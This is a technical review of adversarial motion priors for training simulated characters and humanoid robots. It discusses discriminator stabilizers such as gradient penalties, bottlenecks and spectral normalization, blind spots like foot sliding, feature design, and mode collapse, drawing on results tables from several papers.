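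*PDM* addresses the problem by changing the examples. It first trains a policy to track the recordings in simulation, then trains the discriminator on that policy's motion, including its random variation, so both sources of motion come from the same robot model and simulator. Physically feasible trajectories alone made tracking more accurate and improved the policy that learned from the style reward, but they only slightly reduced the gap between the discriminator's raw scores for the two sources. Adding random variation brought the scores close to the balance that the loss implies, and every input feature contributed to them.

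This suggests that noise was a large part of the shortcut. More noise also made tracking less accurate, probably because it blurs the motion the policy should copy. On a real robot, the method's policy performed a flip on command and managed tasks the baseline policies struggled with.

### When the policy gets ahead

A discriminator's scores are reliable only for motion similar to what it has trained on. If the policy finds a new kind of movement that scores near 1, PPO makes that movement more common, however unnatural it looks. This exploitation of the learned reward is often temporary, because the discriminator then trains on the new movement and scores it lower.

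However, if the discriminator trained only on the latest round, its scores for older kinds of bad motion could drift upwards again, and the policy could return to them. A replay buffer makes this less likely. Peng and colleagues use one that holds 100,000 pairs, or about 24 rounds of motion, to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the newest batch. The discriminator responds more slowly to new tricks as a result, because a batch of 256 pairs from a full buffer contains only about ten from the latest round.

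Peng and colleagues did not test AMP without the buffer. The best evidence for the buffer comes from Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021). In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, they trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of settings and found that the discriminator's training buffer should be as large as possible.

AMP's original buffer of 100,000 pairs may be far too small for current simulators. With 8,192 simulated robots running in parallel, as in *Terrain-as-Mimic*, it would fill in about 12 steps. It would then hold less than half a second of motion from each robot and nothing from earlier policies.

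Because the policy and the discriminator both keep changing, the style reward is a poor measure of progress. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023) trained a policy with tracking and style rewards together. During the first 1,000 epochs, the return for tracking the joints rose quickly while the average style reward fell quickly. The policy was matching the recordings more closely, but the discriminator was also improving at distinguishing the policy's motion from the recorded motion.

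### What the gradient penalty does

AMP adds a third term to the discriminator's loss, the gradient penalty. The gradient of D is a list of slopes, one for each input feature, that describes how fast the score changes when the feature changes. The added term is

(10 / 2) × average over recorded pairs of the squared length of the gradient

The weight of 10 makes it expensive for the discriminator to have a steep score at the recorded motion.

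The usual explanation for this penalty comes from image generation, where one network produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a very simple case. The real data is always the number 0, the generator always outputs one number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope ψ to get a score. As the discriminator pushes θ towards 0, the slope gets steeper. It is steepest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and the discriminator has to reverse the slope.

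Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant if the training steps are infinitely small, so the two networks circle the solution forever. If both networks update at the same time in ordinary-sized steps, they spiral outwards. The ordinary loss does not push the discriminator to flatten its score once the generator is right. Adding a penalty on the score's slope at the real data does, and training then converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

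Only part of this explanation applies to motion. An image generator is trained directly on the discriminator's slope, which gives the change needed in each pixel. A motion policy acts through a physics simulator, and Lee and colleagues say their discriminator's loss doesn't pass back through the simulator and affects the policy only through the reward. PPO never uses the slope itself and limits each update, so a steep slope doesn't push the policy past the recorded motion as hard.

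The score still gets steeper as the policy improves, which makes the reward harder to learn from. Suppose the discriminator has a single input and the score is a linear function of it. The recorded value is always 0, and the policy's value is always s. Without the penalty, the best line gives 1 to the recorded value and −1 to the policy's, so its slope has size 2/s. With AMP's penalty, the best slope has size 2s/(s² + 10).

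| Policy's error s | Slope without the penalty | Slope with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 |

Without the penalty, a value at distance x from the recorded one earns 1 − (x/s)², where s is the policy's current error, and nothing once x is greater than s. The range of values that earn a reward therefore narrows as the policy gets closer to the recorded value. When the error is 0.1, an action that matches the recorded value earns 1 and an action 0.1 away earns 0. If the policy's random variation is larger than that, most attempts earn nothing, and a small change in the discriminator can shift the rewarded range.

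With the penalty, the reward at the same point is smooth and close to 0.75. Moving one unit in either direction changes it by only about 0.01. This stability reduces precision, because removing the last 0.1 of error raises the policy's reward by only 0.001. An exponential tracking kernel has the same weakness near zero error.

A real discriminator is nonlinear, and the penalty applies only at the recorded pairs, so the discriminator could be flat there and fall steeply just beyond them. The penalty's strength also depends on the scale of the input features, so a weight of 10 has a different effect if a designer rescales them. Orsini and colleagues found that in some environments the effect of a stabilizer depended strongly on how they normalized the inputs.

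Spikes in the reward can also spread to the network that predicts future rewards. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) explain in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an overfitted discriminator gives high rewards only in narrow regions around the recorded samples. Adding up the rewards of a whole episode dilutes these spikes. But many algorithms train the prediction for one state partly on the prediction for the next, so the spikes pass into the predictions and mislead the policy.

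### How much the penalty helps

Peng and colleagues trained AMP policies on single clips without the penalty. Performance fluctuated widely during training, and the finished motions had visible artifacts. With the penalty, policies learned many skills much faster. Removing joint velocities from the discriminator's inputs also hurt some motions, but the penalty was the most important component they tested. They report these results as learning curves and video.

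An earlier paper, *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018), compared several stabilizers on a simulated humanoid that imitated one clip at a time. The table gives the average joint rotation error, in radians, over three training runs. The last row shows policies trained with DeepMimic's tracking reward.

| Stabilizer | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinning kick |
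|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Noise on the last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| No discriminator, tracking reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

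The gradient penalty lowered the error on all five skills, by between 16% and 40%. But the average error on the backflip was still very large, at 0.62 radians (36°). These discriminators used the cross-entropy loss, so the penalty may have a larger or smaller benefit with AMP's least-squares loss.

How much a policy needs the penalty also depends on the learning algorithm. Blondé and colleagues tested the penalty on standard simulated bodies. With an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored experience of older policies, agents came close to the expert with the penalty but collected hardly any reward without it. With an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from fresh experience as PPO mostly does, agents reached top performance either way, and on two bodies they learned faster without the penalty. It helped most on the humanoid, the hardest body to control, which fits its importance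 in AMP.

Recent work on humanoids treats the penalty as standard. Lee and colleagues say that it stabilizes training, as does *DAMP*, and *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoids to box, adopts it from AMP. These papers show that researchers widely trust the penalty, but they add no new measurements of its effect.

### Limiting the discriminator's information

The information bottleneck did better than the gradient penalty on four of the five skills and about equally well on the run. It works by making the discriminator less accurate. An encoder turns the character's state into a random code of 128 numbers, and the discriminator receives only the code. A training term limits how much information the code carries about the state. Telling two sources apart perfectly takes one bit, and Peng and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, so the discriminator can't classify every sample with certainty.

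The weight of this term adjusts automatically during training, rising when the code carries too much information and falling when it carries too little. Fixing the weight at a small value gave results no better than training without the bottleneck. A large fixed weight sped up early learning but led to worse final performance.

Plain noise serves a similar purpose by making the two sources overlap. Mescheder and colleagues proved that it makes their simple example converge. It was less dependable on the humanoid, where noise on the inputs reduced the backflip error from 0.74 to 0.42 but slightly increased the errors on the cartwheel and the run. A fixed amount of noise has little effect while the policy's motion is still far from the recordings. Noise inside the network can also fail, because the network can learn internal values so large that the noise no longer matters.

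Combining a bottleneck with a gradient penalty gave the lowest error of any discriminator on every skill except the backflip. On the dance and the run, it also beat the tracking reward. But the AMP paper notes that the method needed a clock to keep the policy and the discriminator in step with the clip, which limited each policy to one motion. The figures therefore don't show how well a bottleneck would work on a large, unlabelled collection, where AMP is most useful.

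### Changing the loss

The evidence for least squares over cross-entropy is mixed. AMP's ablations did not compare the two. *MAAIP* (2023), which trains pairs of simulated characters to fight, tried both and got worse interactions with least squares. The characters trained with it could still perform the basic fighting moves, but they were more prone to mode collapse, repeating the same few sequences. Both losses are still used. *RoboStriker* and Lee and colleagues use least squares, while *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes AMP with cross-entropy and lists gradient penalties and limits on the raw score as optional additions.

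A Wasserstein loss trains the discriminator to maximize the difference between its average scores for the reference motion and for the policy's motion. The scores have no fixed targets, so they can grow without limit unless they are constrained. *HumanMimic* (2023) compared three losses for training a humanoid robot's walking policy, using the same settings and random seeds for each. With the plain Wasserstein loss, the style reward swung so widely that training failed early. Cross-entropy kept the output between 0 and 1, but the style reward still fluctuated a lot. A Wasserstein loss with a soft limit on the scores was the most stable.

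These results come from one training run per loss and don't include least squares. They also mainly concern how steady the reward is, which doesn't guarantee natural motion. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses a similar bounded Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. It applies tanh to keep the scores between −1 and 1, which prevents very large values early in training. Its ablations support using AMP for soccer, but they don't show how much this loss contributes.

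Another option is the hinge loss, which stops pushing scores apart once they pass a set margin. None of these comparisons included it.

### Restricting the weights and slowing the updates

Several general machine learning techniques can also restrain a discriminator. Spectral normalization rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. This limits the slope of the score everywhere, including far from the recordings. During training, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout switches off random inputs and units.

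Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalization worked best overall, with the gradient penalty, weight decay and dropout close behind and about equal. None of them helped much on the four easiest bodies, such as a one-legged hopper. They mattered more for the humanoid and for a robot hand, and more for demonstrations by people than by trained agents. Dropout worked best when it also removed half of the inputs. Dropping inputs might help with the shortcuts that *PDM* describes, since a discriminator can't rely on a few features if they are often missing.

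Blondé and colleagues, by contrast, found that spectral normalization without a gradient penalty helped only slightly. Tuning may explain the difference, because Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of other settings at the same time and looked at the best combinations, while Blondé and colleagues mostly kept theirs fixed. The two studies agree that limiting the slope of the score helps on hard tasks. Blondé and colleagues add that dropout and weight decay also limit the slope indirectly.

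Both studies are limited as evidence about motion imitation because they measured how well agents performed a task, such as running forwards, which a policy could do very well with an ugly gait. The human demonstrations in the larger study covered only opening a door and hammering a nail.

Lowering the discriminator's learning rate is an option that takes less compute. With no other stabilizer, Orsini and colleagues got the best results when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Discriminators with a gradient penalty, spectral normalization, weight decay or dropout were much less sensitive to this setting. AMP uses a gradient penalty, and its discriminator's learning rate is five times the policy's when imitating single clips. A discriminator that learns very slowly is less likely to memorize the clips, but it also gives the policy more time to exploit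 a high score.

The evidence for some other uses of these techniques is anecdotal. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization appeared to make training more stable, and that penalizing large weights appeared to help in an experiment on a real robot. It includes these observations for completeness, without testing them statistically. *Generalized Animal Imitator* limits the size of each discriminator update by clipping the gradient of the discriminator's loss at 0.5, and describes training as relatively stable. But it also uses a gradient penalty and a tracking reward, so the clipping may have contributed little.

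### Learning from stored experience

AMP's replay buffer supplies old motion only to the discriminator, while PPO trains the policy on new steps. Off-policy algorithms train the policy on stored steps too, and in Orsini and colleagues' tests they needed far less experience than PPO. The rewards for stored steps go out of date as the discriminator changes, so Blondé and colleagues recalculate each step's reward with the latest discriminator whenever they use that step.

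Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, combined AMP with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. They trained a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk and trot like a German shepherd from less than two seconds of recorded motion. Soft actor-critic reached a higher average style reward than PPO on flat ground and on waves up to 3 cm high, but it took longer to learn a good policy and needed more memory.

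The style reward is a doubtful basis for this comparison because each training run has its own discriminator. A higher reward can come from better motion or from a weaker discriminator. Lessa and colleagues also compared the robot's joint movements with the dog's, but only for soft actor-critic.

Some evidence comes from the gaits themselves. In *Adversarial Priors Unleashed with Soft Actor Critic*, Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner describe PPO policies whose hind legs moved out of step and whose feet rose to uneven heights, while the soft actor-critic policies kept their legs coordinated. The findings come from three training runs, and the paper calls them preliminary. A fairer test would measure both policies' motion directly against the recording. Peng and colleagues did this when they compared AMP with tracking. They aligned the timing of each motion with the recording, then measured how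 far apart the joints were.

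## Foot sliding and other faults the discriminator cannot see

A discriminator that trains stably can still give a high score to an obvious fault, because it receives only the motion features its designer chose. In AMP, Peng and colleagues compute the score as D(Φ(s), Φ(s′)), where s and s′ are successive states of the body and Φ extracts those features from each. Two movements with the same features get the same score, however different they look on video, so a policy loses no style reward by adopting a fault that leaves the features unchanged.

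### What AMP's discriminator receives

For each frame, AMP's discriminator receives the pelvis velocities, joint rotations and velocities, and hand and foot positions. The pelvis velocities and the hand and foot positions use a coordinate system that moves and turns with the pelvis but stays upright. The score therefore doesn't depend on where the character is or which way it faces, which is sensible because a good walk looks the same in any direction. The inputs also leave out the task, so that designers can use the same approach for different tasks.

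Pelvis height, ground contact and all forces are also missing. Later systems often add the height. *ASE* (2022), which trains reusable skills for a character with a sword and shield, and *Integrating Controllable Motion Skills from Demonstrations* (2024) both include it. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, has a version of AMP based on NVIDIA's code that adds the pelvis's height and tilt. Its discriminator receives 210 numbers, 105 for each of two frames, but none of them measures contact.

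The discriminator in *Generalized Animal Imitator* receives only the changes in a four-legged robot's 12 joint angles. If the robot's feet slipped so badly that it ran on the spot, its joint angles could still match the reference motion, and the style reward would not fall. Another part of the reward would have to penalize the slipping.

### How a foot can slide unnoticed

A planted foot should stay in place while the body moves over it. AMP's features are enough to calculate whether a foot is moving over the ground:

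foot velocity = v + ω × p + (p′ − p) / Δt

Here v is the velocity of the pelvis, p and p′ are the foot's positions relative to the pelvis in the two frames, and Δt is the time between frames, 1/30 of a second. The term ω × p accounts for turning and is zero when the character walks straight ahead.

Suppose a character walks straight at 1.2 m/s, or 4 cm per frame. To stay in place on the ground, a planted foot must move back 4 cm per frame relative to the pelvis. If it moves back only 3 cm, it slides forward over the ground at 0.3 m/s.

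However, this movement is a fault only if the foot is on the ground. In a normal walk, each foot is in the air about 40% of the time and swings forwards at about 3 m/s on average to keep up with the body. AMP's features don't include which foot is touching the ground. Adding the pelvis height helps, because the discriminator can then compute each foot's height above a flat floor. But a swinging foot may pass within a centimetre or two of the floor, so a low foot isn't necessarily in contact.

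The discriminator can therefore penalize sliding only by learning that, in recordings without sliding, certain leg positions almost always occur with a foot velocity near zero. If the policy moves the foot in those leg positions, training lowers the score for that combination because it occurs mostly in the policy's motion. The drop is larger when sliding is more useful for distinguishing the policy's motion from the recordings. A foot sliding at 10 cm/s moves only 3.3 mm between frames. If noise in the policy's actions already distinguishes its motion from the recordings, detecting a 3 mm slide would barely improve the discriminator's loss.

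Peng and colleagues' measure of imitation quality would not have revealed sliding either, because it compares joint positions relative to the pelvis. A character that copied every pose perfectly would have zero error even if its feet skidded across the floor.

### Lying still instead of rolling

The discriminator may also fail to use information that it could calculate. AMP's list includes velocities, although two successive poses already show how fast each joint is moving. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocity features, the poses alone were not enough for some motions. A character that was supposed to roll tended to hold one fixed pose on the ground instead. With the velocity features, the rolling policy's average joint error was 0.088 m, close to the 0.072 m that tracking achieved.

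A likely reason is that successive poses differ very little. A joint that turns at 3 radians per second moves only 0.1 radians in one frame. A motionless joint therefore differs from the recorded one by 0.1 if the discriminator receives only poses, and by 3 if it also receives velocities. AMP's gradient penalty keeps the score from changing steeply, which makes small differences hard to use. In a discriminator with a single feature, the best scores for the recorded motion and the policy's motion would be only 0.002 apart for a difference of 0.1, compared with 0.95 for a difference of 3.

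Lying still also carried little risk, because AMP doesn't end rolling episodes when the body touches the ground. The fixed pose is another local optimum. *MimicKit* describes local optima as more common with AMP than with tracking, especially for very dynamic motions.

### Adding contact and momentum

A designer can give the discriminator the missing information. ADP, the method that Lee and colleagues developed to keep a humanoid on its feet after a push, replaces AMP's entire list of discriminator inputs. Its discriminator receives the velocity of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum and the force on each foot. It also receives a binary flag for whether each foot is touching the ground, the commanded velocity and the robot's current error in following that command.

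Motion clips don't record forces, so Lee and colleagues produced their reference motions with an optimizer. It treats the robot as a single rigid body and finds foot forces that give the commanded velocity within friction limits.

The policies were tested on a simulated Unitree G1 with pushes from four directions, each of which changed the robot's speed by 3 m/s. Recovery times include a fixed penalty for falls.

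| Discriminator features | Pushes survived | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| AMP's joint and limb features | 73.4% | 4.76 s |
| All ADP features | 91.4% | 2.48 s |
| ADP without contact forces | 82.0% | 3.32 s |
| ADP without angular momentum | 45.3% | 6.74 s |
| ADP without contact flags | 30.5% | 8.82 s |

Removing the contact flags had the worst effect, even though the discriminator still received the force on each foot, which is zero when the foot is in the air. As with AMP's joint velocities, it seems to matter whether the designer supplies a feature directly or leaves the discriminator to infer it. Alternatively, small changes to the inputs may make training unreliable, in which case repeated runs might give quite different numbers.

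ADP's discriminator was as important as its features. A hand-written reward for matching the same features survived only 14.1% of the pushes.

The size of ADP's advantage over AMP is uncertain. Lee and colleagues list joint angles, joint velocities, and hand and foot positions as inputs for their version of AMP. They don't list pelvis velocity, which is in the 2021 list and changes immediately when a push occurs. They also report that AMP survived at least 80% of pushes of this strength in a separate test, which conflicts with the 73.4% in the table.

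None of these tests measured foot sliding, and ADP's discriminator is poorly suited to detecting it. Detecting a slide reliably requires both a foot's contact state and its velocity. ADP's discriminator receives contact but not the position or velocity of the feet, while AMP's can calculate a foot's velocity but doesn't receive contact. ADP's discriminator also doesn't receive joint angles, so a policy could walk with one arm in the air and lose little of the discriminator's reward. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ADP does not enforce natural joint movement and suggest combining it with features like AMP's.

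### Faults that take longer than two frames

Two frames show only a thirtieth of a second of motion, and many faults are visible only over a longer period. For example, a jittering joint speeds up and slows down several times a second, but in a single pair of frames this looks like the ordinary change of speed at every footstep.

A limp is harder to detect because every pair of frames may look normal. If the recordings contain both short and long steps, a character could take short steps with its left leg and long ones with its right, and most of its frame pairs would still resemble pairs in the recordings. To detect the limp, the discriminator would have to compare at least two steps, or about 30 frames. Detecting slow drift would take even more frames. A character that veers off course by 2° per second turns less than 0.1° between frames, and AMP's coordinate frame removes the direction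 the character ends up facing.

A longer window gives the discriminator more of the motion at once. PHC, Luo and colleagues' controller, uses about ten frames, and *SkillX* (2026), which trains humanoids to play soccer, also scores segments of several frames. At 30 frames per second, ten frames can contain several shakes of a jittering joint but not a full step, so the discriminator may detect jitter but miss a limp. PHC's motion was relatively smooth, but its energy penalty also discourages shaking, so the longer window may not be the reason.

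When Lee and colleagues varied the window length in ADP, the robot survived 28.1% of pushes with a window of one frame, 49.2% with four, 91.4% with eight and 33.6% with 16. They explain that one frame cannot show how contacts and forces change. A very long window has many more inputs and can give too much weight to small timing differences between the optimized motions and the simulated robot. Only the eight-frame version did better than AMP, so ADP's success depends heavily on this setting.

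Longer windows also mix recorded frames with the policy's own. In Rofunc's code, when an episode starts partway through a clip, the window is filled with the clip's preceding frames. With a ten-frame window, the next nine samples still contain some recorded frames, yet the discriminator learns to score those samples low. They matter little in a 20-second episode but more early in training, when many episodes end within a second.

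### Features that give the policy away

Extra features can also make the discriminator worse. Some reveal where a motion came from but nothing about its style, as the noise in the policy's actions does, so even natural movements can get a low reward.

Pelvis height can help a discriminator detect sliding, but it can also reveal which motion came from the policy. Suppose every planted foot in a dataset is 2 cm below the floor. Simulated feet can't sink that far, so for the same leg position the policy's pelvis is always about 2 cm higher. A discriminator that receives the height can use this offset to identify the policy's motion. AMP's original discriminator can't use the offset, because none of its inputs change when the whole body is higher or lower.

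Uneven ground causes a similar problem. Rofunc's code measures the pelvis height from a fixed level, not from the ground under the character. After the character climbs a metre of stairs, its pelvis would be at a height that never occurs in recordings made on flat ground. Another version of AMP in Rofunc has an option to leave the height out.

ADP's discriminator may use the velocity error to distinguish the policy's motion from the reference motions. The optimizer keeps this error small in the reference motions, but it is large when a robot has just been pushed. If the discriminator does use it, the style reward partly duplicates the task reward for following the command. This could explain some of ADP's quick recovery, but not all of it, because the version without contact flags received the same error and survived far fewer pushes.

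### When the recordings contain sliding

A discriminator can also learn to reward faults in the recordings. Training raises the score of all recorded motion, including frames in which a planted foot slides. If a policy never slides, pairs that show sliding occur only in the recordings, so an ideal discriminator would give them the maximum score of 1. The policy could then raise its reward by starting to slide.

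Video is a common source of such errors. *EmbodMocap* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that footage from a single camera leaves depth ambiguous. If the estimated distance from the camera fluctuates, the whole body moves back and forth, including feet that should be still. Their system reduces the depth ambiguity by filming with two iPhones.

Fitting human motion to a robot can add more foot sliding. *PHUMA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several fitting methods for the Unitree G1. It counted a foot as sliding if the foot moved horizontally at 10 cm/s or more while touching the ground. One method, SINK, reshapes a human body model to the robot's proportions before matching the poses. *PHUMA* then added terms to SINK that penalize specific physical errors. The table gives the percentage of frames that passed each test.

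| Method | No sliding | No floating | Feet not below the floor | Accurate pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse kinematics | 59.7 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 27.6 |
| GMR | 67.7 | 14.7 | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| SINK | 55.4 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 94.8 |
| SINK with joint-limit and ground terms | 53.6 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 94.9 |
| The same with a sliding term | 89.7 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 94.8 |

The sliding term raised the share of frames without sliding from 53.6% to 89.7% and barely changed the other results, so the robot could match the poses without sliding. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the term penalizes the same quantity that the test measures. The table also shows that height could easily reveal which motion came from a policy. With plain SINK, about 85% of frames failed the test for feet below the floor, and with GMR about 85% failed the test for floating.

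Lee, Kim and colleagues also filtered the motions before fitting them. They started with Humanoid-X, which has 231 hours of motion drawn heavily from internet video. They took the floor in each recording to be the height where the most points on the feet clustered. They then cut the recordings into four-second clips and discarded those with jerky movement, too little ground contact or a body not balanced over its feet, which left about 62 hours.

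A tracking policy trained on the full collection followed 50.6% of the test motions to within 15 cm, while one trained on the filtered clips followed 87.0%. Filtering only for ground contact raised success to 82.9%. The test motions came from the cleaned dataset, which favours policies trained on clean data, but success also rose from 39.1% to 79.6% on 504 videos the team recorded separately.

Adding the physical terms to SINK had a much smaller effect. With motion-capture data from AMASS, success rose from 76.2% to 79.5%. But a foot can slide a few centimetres without exceeding the 15 cm limit, so we can tell little from these results about how much the finished policies slid.

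The experiments also used tracking policies, not style discriminators. Clean data may matter more for a discriminator, because one that has learned to accept sliding may reward it at any time, whereas a tracking policy earns reward for sliding only when its current clip contains a slide.

### A discriminator for each body part

A full-body discriminator can also penalize useful combinations of movements that are missing from the recordings. Peng and colleagues trained a character to walk while raising its hand to a target height, using separate clips of walking and waving. The policy learned to do both, reaching 0.885 of the maximum return for walking and 0.891 for waving, but some motion looked unnatural, especially when the target was high. When trained with only the walking clips, the policy mostly ignored the target and reached just 0.306 for waving.

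*Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) divides the body into groups and gives each group its own discriminator and recordings. A character can learn walking from one clip and aiming a weapon from another, without anyone blending the two by hand. Separate discriminators might also detect small faults better, because a foot's movement makes up a larger share of the inputs when the arms are left out.

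Separate discriminators for different body parts can miss poor coordination between them. People normally swing the left arm forwards with the right leg. Suppose one discriminator scores only the arms, another only the legs, and the recorded walking cycle has 30 frames. The recording contains 30 combinations of arm and leg positions, but the two discriminators would accept any of the 30 arm positions with any of the 30 leg positions, or 900 combinations. A character could therefore swing its left arm forwards with its left leg without losing any style reward.

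Physics makes some of these combinations less likely, because a normal arm swing offsets the twisting caused by the legs. A designer can also include the trunk in both groups, so that each discriminator at least compares the limbs in its group with the same part of the body.

### Penalizing slip directly

The simulator computes which feet touch the ground, so a designer can penalize sliding without relying on a discriminator:

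penalty = weight × sum over both feet of (contact × horizontal foot speed)

Contact is 1 for a foot on the ground and 0 for a foot in the air. PHUMA's sliding term has nearly the same form, but contact can also be between 0 and 1. Both terms use speed rather than its square, so they still discourage slow slides, much as Bora's L1 penalty discourages slow drift.

PHUMA's results don't show that the penalty would work as well for a policy. PHUMA fixes the contact times before fitting a motion to the robot, so the fitting program can reduce the penalty only by slowing the foot. A policy also controls when its feet touch the ground, so it could reduce the penalty by hopping, lifting its feet earlier or standing still, without learning to plant its feet properly. Logging how long each foot stays on the ground would help expose these strategies. The penalty also discourages movements in which a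 foot should slide or pivot, such as a spin.

Designers can also penalize other faults directly. NVIDIA's *MDP Components*, a reference page for robot-training software, lists penalties on body acceleration and on the rotation speed of a chosen part, which is meant to reduce shaking. These penalties work even if the discriminator's window is too short to reveal jitter. But a backflip needs high acceleration and fast rotation, so a penalty weight that stops a walking robot from shaking could keep it from learning to flip.

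## Policies that imitate only a few of the reference clips

A policy can produce natural motion while imitating only a few of its reference clips, a failure researchers call mode collapse. For example, a character trained on walking, sword swings and jumps may only ever stand and walk, even though every pair of frames looks natural. The term comes from image generation, where a network trained on many kinds of picture may learn to produce only a few of them.

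AMP has this weakness too. Peng and colleagues write that with a large and varied dataset, the policy is prone to "imitating only a small subset of the example behaviors" and may ignore others that would suit the task better.

### Collapse without a discriminator

Tracking rewards can also lead to mode collapse. To train one policy on several clips, DeepMimic scores the body against each clip and keeps only the best score:

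reward = max(tracking reward for clip 1, …, tracking reward for clip k)

Training a policy on several reference clips worked for five similar ones, one of walking forwards and four of turning. When the character had to follow a changing direction, its motion mostly matched the forward walk on straight stretches and the turning clips during turns. But when the clips were as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them.

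A reward that takes the maximum over the reference clips doesn't depend on how often the policy has already used each clip, so it never favours variety. When trained on each clip separately, the humanoid reached 0.805 of the maximum return on the sideflip and 0.485 on the frontflip. A combined policy that matched these scores would average about 0.65 if it split its time equally between the two flips, and 0.805 if it did only sideflips.

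DeepMimic's solution was to stop the policy from choosing which clip to imitate. In one version, an extra input specifies the clip, and the reward compares the body with that clip alone. A single policy trained this way learned to do frontflips, backflips and sideflips to either side on command. Another version trains a separate policy for each skill and uses their value networks to decide which one acts next. It also needs a rule against picking the same skill twice in a row, so that the character doesn't keep repeating one.

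### What an ideal discriminator pays for variety

An ideal AMP discriminator lowers the reward for any behaviour that the policy overuses, whereas a reward that takes the maximum over clips does not. It gives each pair of frames a style reward of 1 − (p_policy / (p_data + p_policy))², where p_data and p_policy are how often the pair occurs in the recordings and in the policy's motion.

Suppose half of the recordings show walking and half show jumping. A policy that does both perfectly, in equal amounts, earns 0.75 per step. If it only walks, walking is twice as common in its motion as in the recordings, and each step earns 1 − (1/1.5)² = 0.556. Because the policy has not been jumping, its first good jumps would earn close to 1 per step.

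| Time spent walking | Reward for walking | Reward for jumping | Average style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

In theory, then, mode collapse should correct itself, because a policy that mostly walks earns more reward for jumping until it does both equally often.

The average reward drops much less when a policy omits only a small part of the dataset. If jumps made up 5% of the recordings, a policy that never jumped would lose 0.013 per step. With 187 equally common clips, leaving one out would lower the average by about 0.001. A designer who watches only the average style reward would not notice either omission.

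### Why policies collapse anyway

*ASE* shows that even a stronger incentive can fail. Its style reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit, so with an ideal discriminator, a behaviour that the policy never performs would earn an enormous reward. But when the researchers removed the two training objectives that promote variety, a large share of the policy's rollouts (test runs) matched a single clip of idle standing. *RoboStriker* gives mode collapse as a reason for using a gradient penalty, but ASE's discriminator had that penalty too.

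One reason policies imitate only a few clips is that PPO learns only from motion the policy has produced. The reward for jumping has no effect until the policy jumps, and an ideal discriminator gives no reward for a motion that is merely close to a jump. AMP starts episodes at random moments from all the clips, so some begin in mid-jump. However, the policy has no input that identifies the clip, and the reward doesn't require it to continue that clip, so it can land and walk for the rest of the episode.

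Policies are more likely to imitate only a few clips when some clips are harder than others. Suppose a jump receives a reward of 1 per step if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A policy that only walks receives 0.556 per step, so trying to jump increases the expected reward only if more than 55.6% of attempts succeed. A policy early in training will succeed far less often than that, and a fall may also end the episode. Standing still is easier than walking or jumping, which probably explains why the reduced version of ASE converged to it.

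Some policies that appear to have collapsed onto a few clips may have failed to learn a hard skill. *Generalized Animal Imitator* trained a four-legged robot in simulation on a single clip of a forward jump, so the policy had no easier clip to imitate instead. Episodes lasted an average of 161 steps before the robot strayed too far from the reference when the policy had only a style reward, and 422 when tracking rewards were added. For a left turn, the averages were much closer, at 268 and 300.

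An out-of-date discriminator can also hide a collapse. AMP's replay buffer holds about 24 rounds of motion. If a policy walked for 12 rounds and then jumped for 12, the buffer would contain the same mixture as if it had done both throughout. The discriminator would keep giving each behaviour a reward of about 0.75, although the current policy only jumps.

Finally, the task may reward one behaviour more than another. AMP weights the task and style rewards equally, so switching from an even mixture to walking alone increases the total reward if it raises the average task reward by more than 0.194. The mixed policy already walks half of the time, so walking must yield at least 0.389 more task reward per step than jumping.

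Complete collapse requires a slightly larger difference in task reward, because a policy that only walks would still get 0.444 more style reward for a jump than for another step of walking. With a smaller difference, the policy should settle on an uneven mixture. For example, if walking earns 0.25 more task reward per step, the two behaviours earn the same total reward when the policy walks about 75% of the time.

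### When a policy should leave clips out

Designers often want a policy to imitate only some of the reference clips. Peng and colleagues trained a character to move at commanded speeds of 1 to 5 m/s, with 56 clips of walking, jogging and running as its style reference. It walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s. At any one speed it did not imitate most of the dataset, because running clips don't help a character move at walking pace.

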